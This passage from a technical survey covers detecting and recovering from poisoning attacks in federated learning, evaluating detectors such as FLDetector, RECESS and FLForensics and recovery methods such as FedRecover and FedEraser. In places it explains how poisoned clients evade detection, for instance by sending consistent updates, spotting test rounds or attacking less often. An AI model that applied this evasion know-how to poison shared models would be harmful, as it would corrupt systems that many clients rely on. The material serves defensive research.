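| Handwritten digits | 4 / 5 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 44 / 88 | 91 / 100 | 28 / 25 |

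A detector this poor is worse than none. Let π be the share of clients that are malicious, f the share of genuine clients that the detector wrongly flags, and m the share of malicious clients that it misses. After the server removes the flagged clients, the malicious share is

π′ = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Removing flagged clients lowers the malicious share only if the fraction of malicious clients missed and the fraction of genuine clients removed add up to less than 1. FLDetector met that condition in only three of the 15 cases. In the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, it removed 43 of the 80 genuine clients and three of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

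Clients that train honestly on doctored data send updates that fit FLDetector's prediction formula, because their false labels stay the same from round to round. Jia and colleagues conclude that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect these clients. FLDetector did well against the scaling attack on digits and Fashion-MNIST, but those results do not extend to harder datasets.

With LIE, the detector separated malicious from genuine clients perfectly on three datasets, but it removed the genuine ones. LIE updates are close to the average of the genuine updates, in which much of the clients' individual noise cancels out. The server also estimates the curvature from aggregated updates, so a client that sends an update close to the average will probably fit the server's prediction better than any genuine client. *FLDetector* reached the opposite conclusion about LIE, which suggests that the outcome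 depends heavily on the data and the training settings.

### When the attacker is consistent

PoisonedFL shows a more basic problem. FLDetector checks whether a client's update is consistent with its earlier ones, so a client that sends the same malicious update every round passes. In the one-parameter example, the malicious client's update was 13 away from the prediction because the client had reported an honest 4 in the round before. If it had reported −10 in both rounds, the prediction would have been −10 + 2 · (−0.5) = −11, and its update would have been off by only 1.

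PoisonedFL keeps the sign of each parameter's update the same throughout training. Xie and colleagues report that FLDetector classed all of PoisonedFL's malicious clients as benign on all five datasets. FLDetector must also have removed genuine clients on Purchase, because the error rate there was 99.4% with the detector and 70.5% with the median alone. Genuine updates vary with the random batches used to compute them, so fake clients can appear more consistent than real ones.

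Excessive consistency could itself be evidence of an attack. Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts, for each client, how many coordinates of its update changed sign between consecutive rounds, and adds up the counts over a recent window:

xᵢ = Σ (number of coordinates j where sign(gₜⁱ[j]) ≠ sign(gₜ₋₁ⁱ[j])), summed over the last N rounds

The count is zero for every PoisonedFL client and higher for genuine clients, particularly late in training. The server fits two bell curves to the counts and flags the clients in the group with the lower mean. If the distance between the two means is smaller than the spread within each group, the server flags no clients, because chance could explain the difference.

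They also tried a detector that compares clients within each round. PoisonedFL's fake clients all send the same vector, so the distance between their updates is zero, which hardly ever happens with genuine clients. The researchers gave this detector an unrealistic advantage by telling the server how many fake clients there were.

Both detectors accurately identified the fake clients in the original attack, but adapted versions of PoisonedFL defeated them and still ruined the model. Even so, the sign count is quick to compute from updates the server already stores, and it would catch an attacker who uses the published method unchanged. An operator can run it alongside FLDetector, since the two look for opposite indications of an attack.

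### Testing clients instead of watching them

The server can also provoke a response. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, designed a detector that sends each client a test query and examines the reply. To run a test, the server pauses training for a round and does the following for every client:

1. It takes the client's last update, shrinks it to length 1 and adds noise to a few coordinates, which turns its direction slightly.
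2. It sends the result to that client as if it were the aggregated update for the round.
3. It compares the client's reply with the query.

An honest client starts training from the model in the query, and its data move the model in much the same direction as before. Many attackers instead optimise their updates against the aggregate and the other clients' updates, so a small change in the query can produce a large change in the reply. The server keeps a trust score for each client over several tests and gives clients with low scores less weight in the average.

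The defence compares a client's reply with a query built from that client's own earlier update. A hospital with unusual patients can therefore pass even though its updates differ greatly from those of other hospitals, whereas Krum or FLAME might exclude it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues report that this defence reduces accuracy less than seven others, including the median, Krum and FLTrust.

The RECESS paper focuses on untargeted model poisoning, although it also includes tests against other kinds of poisoning. It excludes fake clients such as those in MPAF, on the grounds that injecting large numbers of them is impractical and that a basic rule such as the median or Krum would readily defeat MPAF. The second reason is only partly right. In tests by Xie and colleagues on the Purchase dataset, MPAF had little effect under Multi-Krum but more than doubled the error rate under the median.

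RECESS also assumes that malicious updates change erratically, which PoisonedFL's do not. A client that answers every query with the same signs would probably pass. Malicious clients could also detect a test by comparing the models they received, because in an ordinary round the server sends everyone the same one. They could then behave honestly until the test ended. A server could make this harder by sending the same query to several clients, but the query would then not match each client's history.

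### Checking whether real training could produce the update

Another approach is to test whether training could have produced an update. In FedREDefense, a 2024 detector, the server searches for a small synthetic dataset that reproduces a client's update when the global model trains on it. The reconstruction error is the distance between the client's update and the best reproduction. A small dataset can usually reproduce a genuine update fairly well because that update came from real data, but an update that the attacker constructed directly need not correspond to any dataset.

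This test does not require clients to resemble one another, and consistency over time does not help an attacker pass it. It should therefore be better than FLDetector at detecting fake clients that send arbitrary vectors. Like FLDetector, however, it misses doctored data, because a client that trains on false labels sends an update that a dataset with false labels can reproduce. The search also takes a lot of computation, since the server has to run it separately for each client. And it brings the server closer to reconstructing private data, which federated learning is supposed to prevent.

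*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) introduced the SafeFL detector in response to earlier ones that wrongly flag many benign clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. The server collects a series of global models, generates a synthetic dataset from them rather than from individual updates, and judges each client's model by how it behaves on that dataset. Unlike FLTrust, SafeFL needs no clean data at the start.

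Judging clients by how their models behave on synthetic data should help against PoisonedFL, whose updates make the model worse however consistent they are. The weak point is that the synthetic data are built from the global models, so they may be misleading if an attack has already corrupted those models. A backdoor is also hard to detect this way, because the client's model behaves normally unless the synthetic data happen to contain the trigger.

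### Tracing the attackers after a misprediction

If a backdoor went undetected during training, a user's report of a strange prediction may still expose it later. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics to start from one misclassified input and identify the clients that caused the error. It requires the server to have saved the global model and the clients' updates from some rounds, which they call check points.

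Let x be the misclassified input and y the label that the model wrongly gives it. The loss ℓ(x, y; w) is high when the model considers y unlikely. It must have fallen during training, and the server divides the fall among the clients. For a small change in the model,

ℓ(x, y; wₜ₊₁) − ℓ(x, y; wₜ) ≈ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

If client i alone had determined the step, the model would have changed by −η · gₜⁱ. The client's influence score is therefore its total contribution to the fall:

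sᵢ = Σ η · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜⁱ, summed over the check points in which client i took part

Jia and colleagues have the server add updates, so their formula has a minus sign. In their experiments, they also rescale each update to length 1 so that its size does not affect the client's influence.

A high score does not prove that a client is malicious. If the backdoor makes the model call green cars birds, a genuine client with many photographs of birds also pushes the model towards answering "bird", whatever the input. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, in the same way, using an input x′ that has nothing to do with the attack. Random pixels with the label "bird" are enough. The three kinds of client then differ:

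| Client | Score on the reported input, s | Score on the unrelated input, s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | High | Low |
| Genuine, with many examples of the label | High | High |
| Other genuine | Low | Low |

The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using an algorithm that does not require the number of groups in advance. It treats every group with a positive average s as suspect. It then flags each suspect group whose ratio of average s′ to average s is no higher than the same ratio for all suspects combined.

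Suppose 20 malicious clients each have s = 0.10 and s′ = 0.01, and 10 genuine clients with many birds each have s = s′ = 0.08. The ratio s′/s is 0.1 for the malicious group and 1.0 for the genuine group. For all 30 suspects together, it is 1.0 / 2.8, or about 0.36, so the server flags only the malicious group.

In the tests where FLDetector failed, FLForensics correctly classified at least 95% of clients in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of genuine clients. It missed malicious clients only in the edge attack, where it missed 10% of them on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% on ImageNet-Fruits. A version without the second score wrongly flagged at least 10% of genuine clients in nearly every case.

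The comparison with FLDetector is somewhat unfair, because FLForensics is given an example of the attack and FLDetector is not. FLForensics also depends on that example being real. If only one group is suspect, its ratio equals the combined ratio, so the server always flags it. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger too small to work, the method flagged 12.5% of honest clients and missed every malicious one. An operator who runs it on an ordinary error could therefore exclude honest clients who merely have many examples of one label. Jia and colleagues suggest that the server flag nobody if s and s′ are similar for every suspect group, because the input is then probably an ordinary error.

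Attackers can hide from FLForensics to some extent by attacking less often. When each malicious client attacked in a random half of the rounds, the method missed 10% of them and the backdoor still worked 55% of the time. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues argue that attackers can therefore evade detection only by weakening the attack. They also prove that malicious clients have a lower ratio than genuine ones when both have positive scores, but the proof assumes that every client takes part in every check point and that the loss is locally linear.

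Storage is manageable for a small system. With 100 clients, 150 checkpoints for the CIFAR-10 model took up 15 gigabytes. Ten checkpoints were enough to find every malicious client, though the method then wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. With 6,500 phones in each round, 150 checkpoints for the same model would take up about a terabyte.

Sparse participation is a bigger obstacle. FLForensics still made no errors when the server selected only 10% of clients per round, but in that test the server saved every round. If Google had saved only every tenth round of its Japanese keyboard training, more than three quarters of the contributing phones would not appear in any checkpoint, so the server would have no basis for judging them.

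### Choosing a threshold

All these methods rank or group clients by suspicion, and the operator has to decide how much suspicion justifies removing one. Let P be the probability that a client is malicious given its score, C_miss the cost of leaving a malicious client in the system, and C_excl the cost of excluding a genuine one. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when P · C_miss exceeds (1 − P) · C_excl, or

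P > C_excl / (C_excl + C_miss)

If missing an attacker does nine times as much harm as wrongly excluding an honest client, the operator should remove any client that is more than 10% likely to be malicious.

The probability P that a client is malicious depends on its score and on how common attackers are. Suppose a certain score is 100 times as common among malicious clients as among genuine ones. If 20% of clients are malicious, as in many experiments, a client with this score has a 96% chance of being malicious. If only 0.1% are malicious, the chance is 9%, and the operator in this example should leave the client in.

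By the same arithmetic, published error rates make detectors look more useful than they would be in a large system with few malicious clients. Suppose a detector catches every malicious client but wrongly flags 3.8% of genuine ones. Among 100 clients of whom 20 are malicious, it would flag about 23, and only 3 of those would be genuine. Among 100,000 clients of whom 100 are malicious, it would flag nearly 3,900, and about 97% of those would be genuine. Jia and colleagues did not test malicious shares below 10% because they consider the attacks ineffective there.

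The harm from missed attackers and wrongful exclusions also depends on how many clients are involved. A few missed attackers may do little damage if the server uses a robust aggregation rule, so detection only has to reduce them to a number the rule can tolerate. Above that number, each additional missed attacker can do great damage. Wrongful exclusions do more harm when they fall on clients with similar data, such as the few hospitals that treat a rare disease.

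Before an attack occurs, an operator can measure how often its test would exclude genuine clients by training with clients it trusts, such as staff devices or verified institutions, and recording their scores. If it sets the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of these scores, it will exclude about one trusted client in a thousand each time it applies the test. But if errors in different rounds were independent, a test in each of 1,000 rounds would exclude 63% of genuine clients at least once. The operator should therefore set its target for wrongful exclusions over the whole of training. The trusted clients also need data as varied as the real population's, or the threshold will be too strict for unusual clients.

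Missed attackers are harder to measure because future attacks may differ from known ones. The operator can add simulated attackers to the same trial and count how many stay below the threshold. The trial should include clients that train on doctored data and clients that push consistently in one direction, since FLDetector did badly against both. If m + f is close to 1 for any plausible attack, the operator should not use that detector to remove clients automatically.

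RECESS reduces a client's weight as its trust score falls, so a mistake does less harm and the client can regain that weight. An operator can do the same with clients in the uncertain range, then wait for more updates or run a different test before removing them. Using two tests helps most when they fail for different reasons, as prediction error and sign counts do.

The threshold should also depend on the evidence that attackers are present. In ordinary training, attackers are probably rare, so a strict threshold protects genuine clients from exclusion. Once FLForensics or a user's report has confirmed a backdoor, attackers are much more likely to be present, and the operator should accept more wrongful exclusions to catch them. This matters most just before the operator rebuilds the model, because a missed attacker can poison the new one too.

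## Rebuilding the model from stored updates

After removing the detected clients, the server has to produce the model that the remaining clients would have trained without them. It can retrain from scratch with the remaining clients, or replay its history, the global models and updates it stored during the original training, without involving the clients. FedRecover, a method by Cao and colleagues, calculates most updates from the history and asks the remaining clients to compute the rest.

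### Why replaying honest updates fails

Retraining repeats the original procedure with a new model. In Cao and colleagues' main test on handwritten digits, 20 of 100 clients are malicious and training lasts 2,000 rounds. The 80 remaining clients would have to compute 160,000 updates to retrain the model.

Replaying the remaining clients' stored updates requires no work from them, but it produces a model little better than random guessing. The clients computed those updates from models that the attack had already altered.

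In a simple example, two clients train a model with one parameter, w. The genuine client has the loss (w − 1)², so its gradient is 2(w − 1) and its loss is lowest at w = 1. The malicious client sends −12 in every round. The server starts at w = 3, averages the two updates and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The parameter rises towards w = 7, where the genuine client sends 12 and the two updates cancel. Most of the genuine client's stored updates are therefore close to 12.

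In a replay, the server returns to w = 3 and subtracts 0.1 × 12 in nearly every round. The stored updates offset the attacker's updates, which the replay leaves out, so the model passes 1 after four rounds and keeps falling, reaching −109 after 100 rounds.

The longer an attack lasts, the more the server has to correct. *FedTrident* (2026), which studies road-condition classifiers, uses a correction term for each round to represent how that round's global model affected later training. The sum of these terms is smaller if the server removes the attacker early.

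### Correcting each stored update

FedRecover adjusts every stored update for the distance between the poisoned model and the new one. Let w̄ₜ be the global model that the server stored in round t, ḡₜⁱ the update that client i sent in that round, and ŵₜ the model that the server is now rebuilding. The estimated update is

ĝₜⁱ = ḡₜⁱ + Bᵢ · (ŵₜ − w̄ₜ)

where Bᵢ is an L-BFGS estimate of the client's average Hessian. This is the prediction formula behind FLDetector, used differently. FLDetector predicts from one round to the next within a single training run, while FedRecover predicts from the original run to the new one within the same round.

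In the one-parameter example, the curvature is 2. When the poisoned model is at 7 and the rebuilt model is at 1.5, the server takes the stored update of 12 and adds 2 · (1.5 − 7) = −11. The result, 1, is the gradient the genuine client would compute at 1.5. The estimate is exact because the curvature is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the curvature varies between the two models, so it is only approximate.

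L-BFGS needs pairs of differences to estimate the curvature, and these come from exact updates, which clients compute afresh during recovery. If client i computes an exact update gₜⁱ at the rebuilt model, the server obtains the pair

Δw = ŵₜ − w̄ₜ and Δgⁱ = gₜⁱ − ḡₜⁱ

Cao and colleagues keep the latest two pairs for each client, so every client has its own Bᵢ, whereas FLDetector uses one estimate for all clients. When they tried a shared estimate for recovery, the accuracy of the rebuilt model could fall almost to the level of random guessing.

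A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a second genuine client has the loss 3(w − 1)², with a curvature of 6. At w = 7 the two clients' stored updates are 12 and 36, and at w = 2 their true gradients are 2 and 6. With a shared curvature of 4, the server would estimate those gradients as −8 and 16. The errors cancel in a plain average, but they may not cancel in a median or a trimmed mean, which works on individual values. They also grow with the distance between the two models. A detector can tolerate these errors because it only has to rank clients, but a recovery method builds them into the model.

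*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) had already used the same correction to delete training examples from a centralised model. It was up to 6.5 times as fast as retraining, with a negligible loss of accuracy. However, it computes the gradients of the deleted examples, which a federated server cannot do because it does not have the data. It also assumes that the deleted examples are a very small fraction of the training data, so the old and new models stay close. A federated server may have to remove a fifth of its clients, all of which sent updates meant to corrupt the model.

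FedRecover starts from the initial model, which the server created before any client sent an update. Apart from the estimated client updates, its rounds work the same way as the original training, with the same learning rate and aggregation rule.

### When the server asks for exact updates

If the server relied on estimates alone, their errors would accumulate from round to round. It therefore requests exact updates at the start, at regular intervals, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and at the end.

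The first 20 rounds are a warm-up in which every remaining client computes exact updates, which give the server the pairs it needs for L-BFGS. The first round supplies no useful pair, because the rebuilt model is still identical to the stored one and Δw is zero. The two models differ in later rounds because the rebuilt one excludes the malicious updates. A longer warm-up required more work from the clients without making the model more accurate.

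The curvature that the server measures during the warm-up comes from a barely trained model and soon becomes outdated. After the warm-up, all remaining clients therefore compute an exact update every tenth round. This periodic correction gives the server a fresh pair for each client and lets the model take one step without estimation error. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the test error rate hardly changed for intervals of up to ten rounds but rose at longer intervals.

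An estimate can also be badly wrong between corrections. The L-BFGS formula divides by the inner product of Δg and Δw, so the estimate can become enormous if that product is close to zero. A single huge update may ruin the model, so the server compares every estimate with a threshold τ. If any coordinate of a client's estimate exceeds τ, the server asks only that client for an exact update.

The server sets the threshold τ from the stored updates of the remaining clients. For each round, it finds a value that at most one in a million of their coordinates exceeds, and τ is the largest of these values. Allowing a larger share of coordinates to exceed the value lowers τ, which slightly reduces the error rate but makes the server request exact updates more often. Some stored gradients may be unusually large because clients computed them on the poisoned model. In the one-parameter example they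 reach 12, while retraining from w = 3 would never produce a gradient above 4. After a severe attack, τ may therefore be too high to catch some bad estimates.

In the last five rounds, all remaining clients compute exact updates again. If training ended on a round with estimated updates, no later round would correct the error, and the final model's accuracy could vary from run to run.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover without each of these safeguards except the warm-up, which it requires. The table shows the test error rate after recovery from the Trim attack and the share of client work saved compared with retraining. All values are percentages.

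| Version | Digits, error | Digits, saving | Purchase, error | Purchase, saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedRecover | 7 | 88 | 13 | 86 |
| No periodic correction | 37 | 93 | 35 | 97 |
| No abnormality check | 26 | 89 | 14 | 88 |
| No final tuning | 9 | 88 | 18 | 86 |

Periodic correction mattered most on both datasets. The abnormality check was important for digits but made almost no difference on Purchase, where the final exact rounds mattered more.

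On digits, periodic correction also seems to prevent abnormal estimates. Without it, only 25 of the 2,000 rounds are scheduled to be exact, which would save almost 99% of the work. The measured saving was 93%, so the abnormality check must have triggered about 115 further updates from the average client. In the full version, which includes periodic correction, the same calculation gives only about 18. But on Purchase, the check triggered few updates with or without periodic correction.

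The estimates are as necessary as the exact updates, because the scheduled exact updates are evidently too few to train a model by themselves. When Cao and colleagues kept only the scheduled exact updates and left out the estimates, the error rates on digits after the Trim attack were 52% with plain averaging, 67% with the median and 61% with the trimmed mean. With the estimates, they were 5%, 8% and 7%.

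### How much work the clients save

Let T be the total number of rounds, T_w the number of warm-up rounds, T_c the interval between corrections and T_f the number of final exact rounds. Before any abnormality checks, each client computes an exact update in

T_w + T_f + ⌊(T − T_w − T_f) / T_c⌋

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the digits this is 20 + 5 + ⌊1,975 / 10⌋ = 222 rounds out of 2,000, a saving of 88.9%. The 80 remaining clients compute 17,760 updates instead of 160,000. The measured savings on digits were between 87% and 89%. In one test that Cao and colleagues broke down by client, every client saved between 88.5% and 88.9%, so the abnormality check did not place an unfair burden on a few of them.

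The interval between corrections affects the saving most. Halving it to five rounds would reduce the saving to 79%, while doubling it to 20 would raise the saving only to about 94% and could make the model less accurate.

The saving is also much smaller for short training runs, because the number of warm-up and final rounds stays the same. With the same settings, a run of 200 rounds has 42 exact rounds and saves 79%, while a run of 40 rounds has 26 and saves only 35%. An operator whose model trains in a few dozen rounds has little reason to use FedRecover.

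Non-IID data reduce the saving further. When Cao and colleagues distributed the digits more unevenly among clients, recovering from the Trim attack saved less, because more estimates exceeded the threshold. The rebuilt models were about as accurate as retrained ones over a wide range of unevenness. With extremely uneven data both had relatively high error rates, but the aggregation rules do badly on such data even without an attack.

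An operator could instead reduce the communication needed for retraining by having each client train on several batches of data before it reports, so that the model converges in fewer rounds. With 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but the clients did more than 30 times as much computation. With up to about 30 batches, retraining needed more communication than FedRecover as well as more computation. Retraining this way may still be the better choice if devices have plenty of computing power and a slow connection.

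### How far the result can be from a retrained model

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the model that FedRecover produces and the one that retraining would produce. Their theorem assumes that

- each client's loss is strongly convex and smooth, which means that its curvature lies between two positive numbers μ and L in every direction;
- no estimated update is further than M from the exact one;
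- the server uses plain averaging, with a learning rate of at most 1/L;
- the server has detected every malicious client, and it does not use the abnormality check.

Let wₜ be the retrained model in round t, and let q = √(1 − ημ). Then

‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ · ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM · (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q)

The proof follows the gap between the two models from one round to the next. When the loss is strongly convex, gradients pull any two models towards the same minimum, so an exact round multiplies the gap by at most q. An estimated round does the same but can add an error of up to ηM:

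gap after the round ≤ q · (gap before the round) + ηM

Applying this inequality t times gives the theorem.

The first term of the bound is what remains of the initial gap. It is zero if retraining and FedRecover start from the same model. Otherwise it is multiplied by q each round. With ημ = 0.01, q is about 0.995 and the term halves about every 138 rounds.

The second term does not disappear, however long training lasts. With ημ = 0.01, the fraction 1 / (1 − q) is about 200, so the gap can reach about 200ηM. This equals 2M/μ, so a lower learning rate would leave it almost unchanged. Each error would add less to the gap, but its effect would last for proportionally more rounds.

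If the estimates are perfect, M is zero and the rebuilt model converges to the retrained one. Cao and colleagues use this case to argue that the gap shrinks exponentially as the clients do more work. The argument is weak because the extra work comes only from adding rounds of training, and the clients would not need to compute exact updates in those rounds if the estimates were perfect. When the estimates are imperfect, extra rounds cannot bring the bound below about 2M/μ.

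The theorem also does not explain why periodic correction is so effective. If every tenth round adds no error, the limit falls only from about 200ηM to about 180ηM. The corrections must help mainly by keeping the curvature estimates accurate, which reduces M, but the theorem takes M as given.

M, the assumed limit on the error of the estimates, is also likely to depend on the attack. The error of an estimate is the error in the curvature multiplied by the distance between the poisoned and rebuilt models, so an attack that moves the model further should make the estimates worse. Wu and colleagues prove, without assuming such a limit, that the gap in their method shrinks faster than the share of examples that the operator deletes. But their proof requires that share to be small and the loss to be strongly convex.

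Neural networks do not meet the assumptions of either theorem, because their losses are not convex and two training runs can end at different minima that are equally accurate. Cao and colleagues also had the clients train on random batches, while the theorem covers gradients computed over all of a client's data. The evidence that FedRecover works on neural networks is therefore experimental.

### Results on neural networks

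Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on digits, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase and a dataset of smartphone sensor readings for recognising six activities, such as walking and sitting. The sensor data came from 30 people, each treated as one client. For the other datasets, the researchers divided the data among 100 simulated clients. One client in five was malicious and attacked in every round. The researchers ran both the Trim attack and a backdoor attack with scaled-up updates against each of three aggregation rules: plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean.

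FedRecover's error rates and attack success rates were similar to those of retraining across these combinations. On digits, with the trimmed mean and 40 backdoor clients out of 100, both methods cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.01 and gave a test error rate of 0.07, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. With only 20 backdoor clients, the error rate was slightly higher, at 0.09, so differences of one or two percentage points between single runs probably mean little.

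These networks are small, with at most two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Every client took part in every round, and the main tests were run as if the server had identified all the attackers.

Two later tests were less favourable to FedRecover, although in both the researchers were comparing it with their own method. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier for 200 rounds with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The table gives recovery time in seconds and their other results in per cent.

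| Method | Accuracy after Trim attack | Time | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8 | 406 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 790 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 744 |

FedRecover removed the backdoor but lost five to seven points of accuracy, likely because each client went through its data five times before sending an update. The update was therefore the sum of many steps, each computed at a different model, while the prediction formula describes the gradient at a single model. In Cao and colleagues' tests, each client trained on one batch per round, so its update was a single gradient.

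In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the clients also trained for five local rounds at a time, and the loss of the model FedRecover was rebuilding often jumped to extreme values. Operators commonly have clients take several steps per round to reduce communication, so they should test FedRecover with their own local settings before relying on it.

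FedRecover was also slower than retraining in both tests. Zhao and colleagues measured a total time almost twice that of retraining. Jiang and colleagues measured 2.67 seconds per round on digits, compared with 1.47 for retraining, which made FedRecover about 80% slower. On the larger images of CIFAR-10, it was about 25% slower, at 15.14 seconds per round compared with 12.14.

These times are consistent with the savings for clients, because FedRecover moves work from the clients to the server and a simulation's running time includes both. In a real system, waiting for clients can take much longer than the server's calculations. A training round for the Japanese Gboard model, for example, took about 18 minutes on average. An estimated round involves no waiting unless the abnormality check triggers a request for a client's exact update, so FedRecover could finish sooner than retraining in practice,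 though neither test measured this.

### Fine-tuning on clean data instead

If the server can obtain clean data of its own, it can fine-tune the poisoned model, which means training it further on those data. Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with FedRecover on digits. They trained the poisoned model for 100 passes over the clean examples and needed about 1,000 examples to bring the test error rate and the attack success rate down to FedRecover's level.

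Those examples came from the same distribution as the clients' combined data. The researchers then kept the number of examples at 1,000 but randomly changed the proportions of the ten digits. The error rate rose as the proportions moved further from those of the training data. A model fine-tuned on very few sevens, for instance, may get worse at recognising them.

Cao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is insufficient when the clean dataset is small or unrepresentative. When the dataset is large enough and representative, fine-tuning has considerable advantages. It needs no stored updates and no work from the clients, and labelling 1,000 images of digits takes little work. The server also does not need to know which clients were malicious, so detection errors cannot affect the repair itself, although an attacker who remains in the system could poison the model again in later training.

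Most operators use federated learning because they cannot collect representative data. A company that trains a keyboard model cannot easily obtain a fair sample of private messages, and a server that coordinates hospitals may have no patient records. Such operators need the clients' help, either for retraining or for the exact rounds of FedRecover.

### What the server must store and compute

FedRecover requires the server to store every client update and every global model. The storage grows in proportion to the number of clients, the number of rounds in which each takes part, and the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 gigabytes in their experiments. For a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, they estimate about 100 terabytes, or roughly one megabyte per update, if the model is ResNet-20, a small image classifier. A large company could afford this because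 the server can use ordinary hard disks. However, a model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 10 petabytes.

Each estimate probably takes much less computation than Cao and colleagues suggest. They say the computation grows in proportion to d²s, where d is the number of parameters and s the number of stored pairs. For a million parameters and two pairs, that is about two trillion operations. Wu and colleagues give 6sd + d operations, plus a small term for inverting a matrix whose size depends only on s, which comes to about 13 million. The lower figure fits the algorithm both groups use, since it only multiplies and adds vectors and never writes out the Hessian. The digits test needed about 142,000 estimates. With a million parameters, all of them together would take just under two trillion operations by Wu and colleagues' formula, about as many as Cao and colleagues' formula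 gives for one estimate.

Storage and computation therefore do not rule out FedRecover for a large system, but infrequent participation by clients may. To estimate a client's update in a given round, the server needs the update it stored from that client in the same round. It also needs at least one exact update from the client to measure the curvature of the client's loss, and Cao and colleagues used two. The phones that trained the Japanese Gboard model each took part just over twice on average, so two exact updates per phone would leave almost nothing to estimate.

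Cao and colleagues say that FedRecover also works when the server selects only some of the clients in each round, but they describe and analyse it with all clients taking part. FedRecover suits a stable group of organisations much better. Twenty hospitals training a model with 100 million parameters for 2,000 rounds would produce about 16 terabytes of updates, and all the hospitals would probably still be available when the server needed exact updates.

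## Recovering with less storage, less time or more privacy

FedRecover stores every client's update from every round. Other methods store less but need more work from the clients or clean data on the server. Most of them come from research on federated unlearning, the removal of a client's influence from a trained global model. That research began partly in response to privacy law, such as the right to be forgotten in the EU's data protection regulation, so its early tests often removed an ordinary client rather than an attacker.

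### FedEraser: old lengths, new directions

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced the first such method, FedEraser. During training, the server stores the clients' updates only at intervals, for example in every second round. To rebuild the model, it returns to the initial one and goes through the stored rounds in order. In each of them

1. the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model, for example for half the usual number of local passes, and each sends a new update ĝⁱ;
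2. the server gives each new update the length of the update ḡⁱ that the same client sent in the original run;
3. the server averages the results, weighted by dataset size, and applies the average to the model.

The corrected update is therefore

g̃ⁱ = ‖ḡⁱ‖ · ĝⁱ / ‖ĝⁱ‖

Brief training is enough to find roughly the right direction for each update, and the stored length makes up for the skipped training passes. The first stored round needs no new training, because the clients computed those updates on a model that no attacker had altered.

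Halving both the number of rounds and the training in each round cuts the clients' computation to a quarter. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 times on four datasets. Accuracy differed from a retrained model's by an average of 0.61 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser reached 56% accuracy, compared with 41% for a plain replay of the stored updates. In these tests they removed one of 20 clients, and that client was not malicious.

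After an attack, the stored updates can be too long for recovery. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the genuine client's stored updates grow from 4 towards 12 as the attack moves the model away from the minimum at w = 1. If the server stored every round, FedEraser would correct the direction, so the model would not keep moving away from the minimum as it does in a plain replay. But late in the recovery every step would still be about 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 long, however close the model was to the minimum, so the model would keep jumping back and forth across w = 1. In a run without an attack, the stored updates shrink as the model converges, and the steps shrink with them.

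A longer interval saves more storage and time. Liu and colleagues suspect that it also leaves more of the removed client's influence in the model, because accuracy on that client's data rose with the interval. On the Purchase dataset, that accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.7% as the interval grew from one round to ten. But accuracy on separate test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model mostly became better at the task in general. The removed client can affect the result only through the lengths of other clients' updates, so its data can have little influence.

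### Crab: storing the rounds that matter

Crab, the method by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same correction but stores updates more selectively. The server keeps all updates in a temporary buffer until the model's loss has fallen by 10%. It then uses KL divergence to measure how much the predictions of each model in the buffer differ from those of the next. It stores the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most, deletes the others and starts a new buffer. If the loss falls by 90% over training, the server goes through 21 full buffers.

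Within each stored round, the server also ranks the clients by how closely their updates match the direction of the aggregate, and stores only the updates from the top 70%. With 60% of rounds stored, this leaves 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the full history.

Jiang and colleagues define the loss and the predictions over the clients' combined data. The server cannot see that data, so an operator would need a reference dataset or regular reports from the clients.

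The ranking also favours clients that agree with the majority. A hospital with unusual patients may rarely make the top 70%, so its data would contribute little to the recovery. A strong attack also shifts the aggregate in the attackers' direction. In the hardest test by Jiang and colleagues, ten of 20 clients were malicious and the server stored 14 updates per round. If all ten attackers ranked among the top 14, removing them would leave only four honest updates.

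### How Crab picks an earlier model

Crab does not return to the initial model. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server looks for the latest stored model that they had not yet affected much. For each stored round, it combines the updates with and without the malicious clients, and takes the length of the difference as the attackers' influence. It adds up these lengths from the start of training and chooses the latest model for which

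attackers' total influence ≤ β · honest clients' total influence

Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.3, which limits the attackers' total to 0.3 times the honest total. Suppose the attackers' total over the first four stored rounds is 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4, while the honest total is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The limits are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The attackers first exceed the limit in the fourth round, so the server goes back to the third stored model and the clients repeat only the stored rounds after it.

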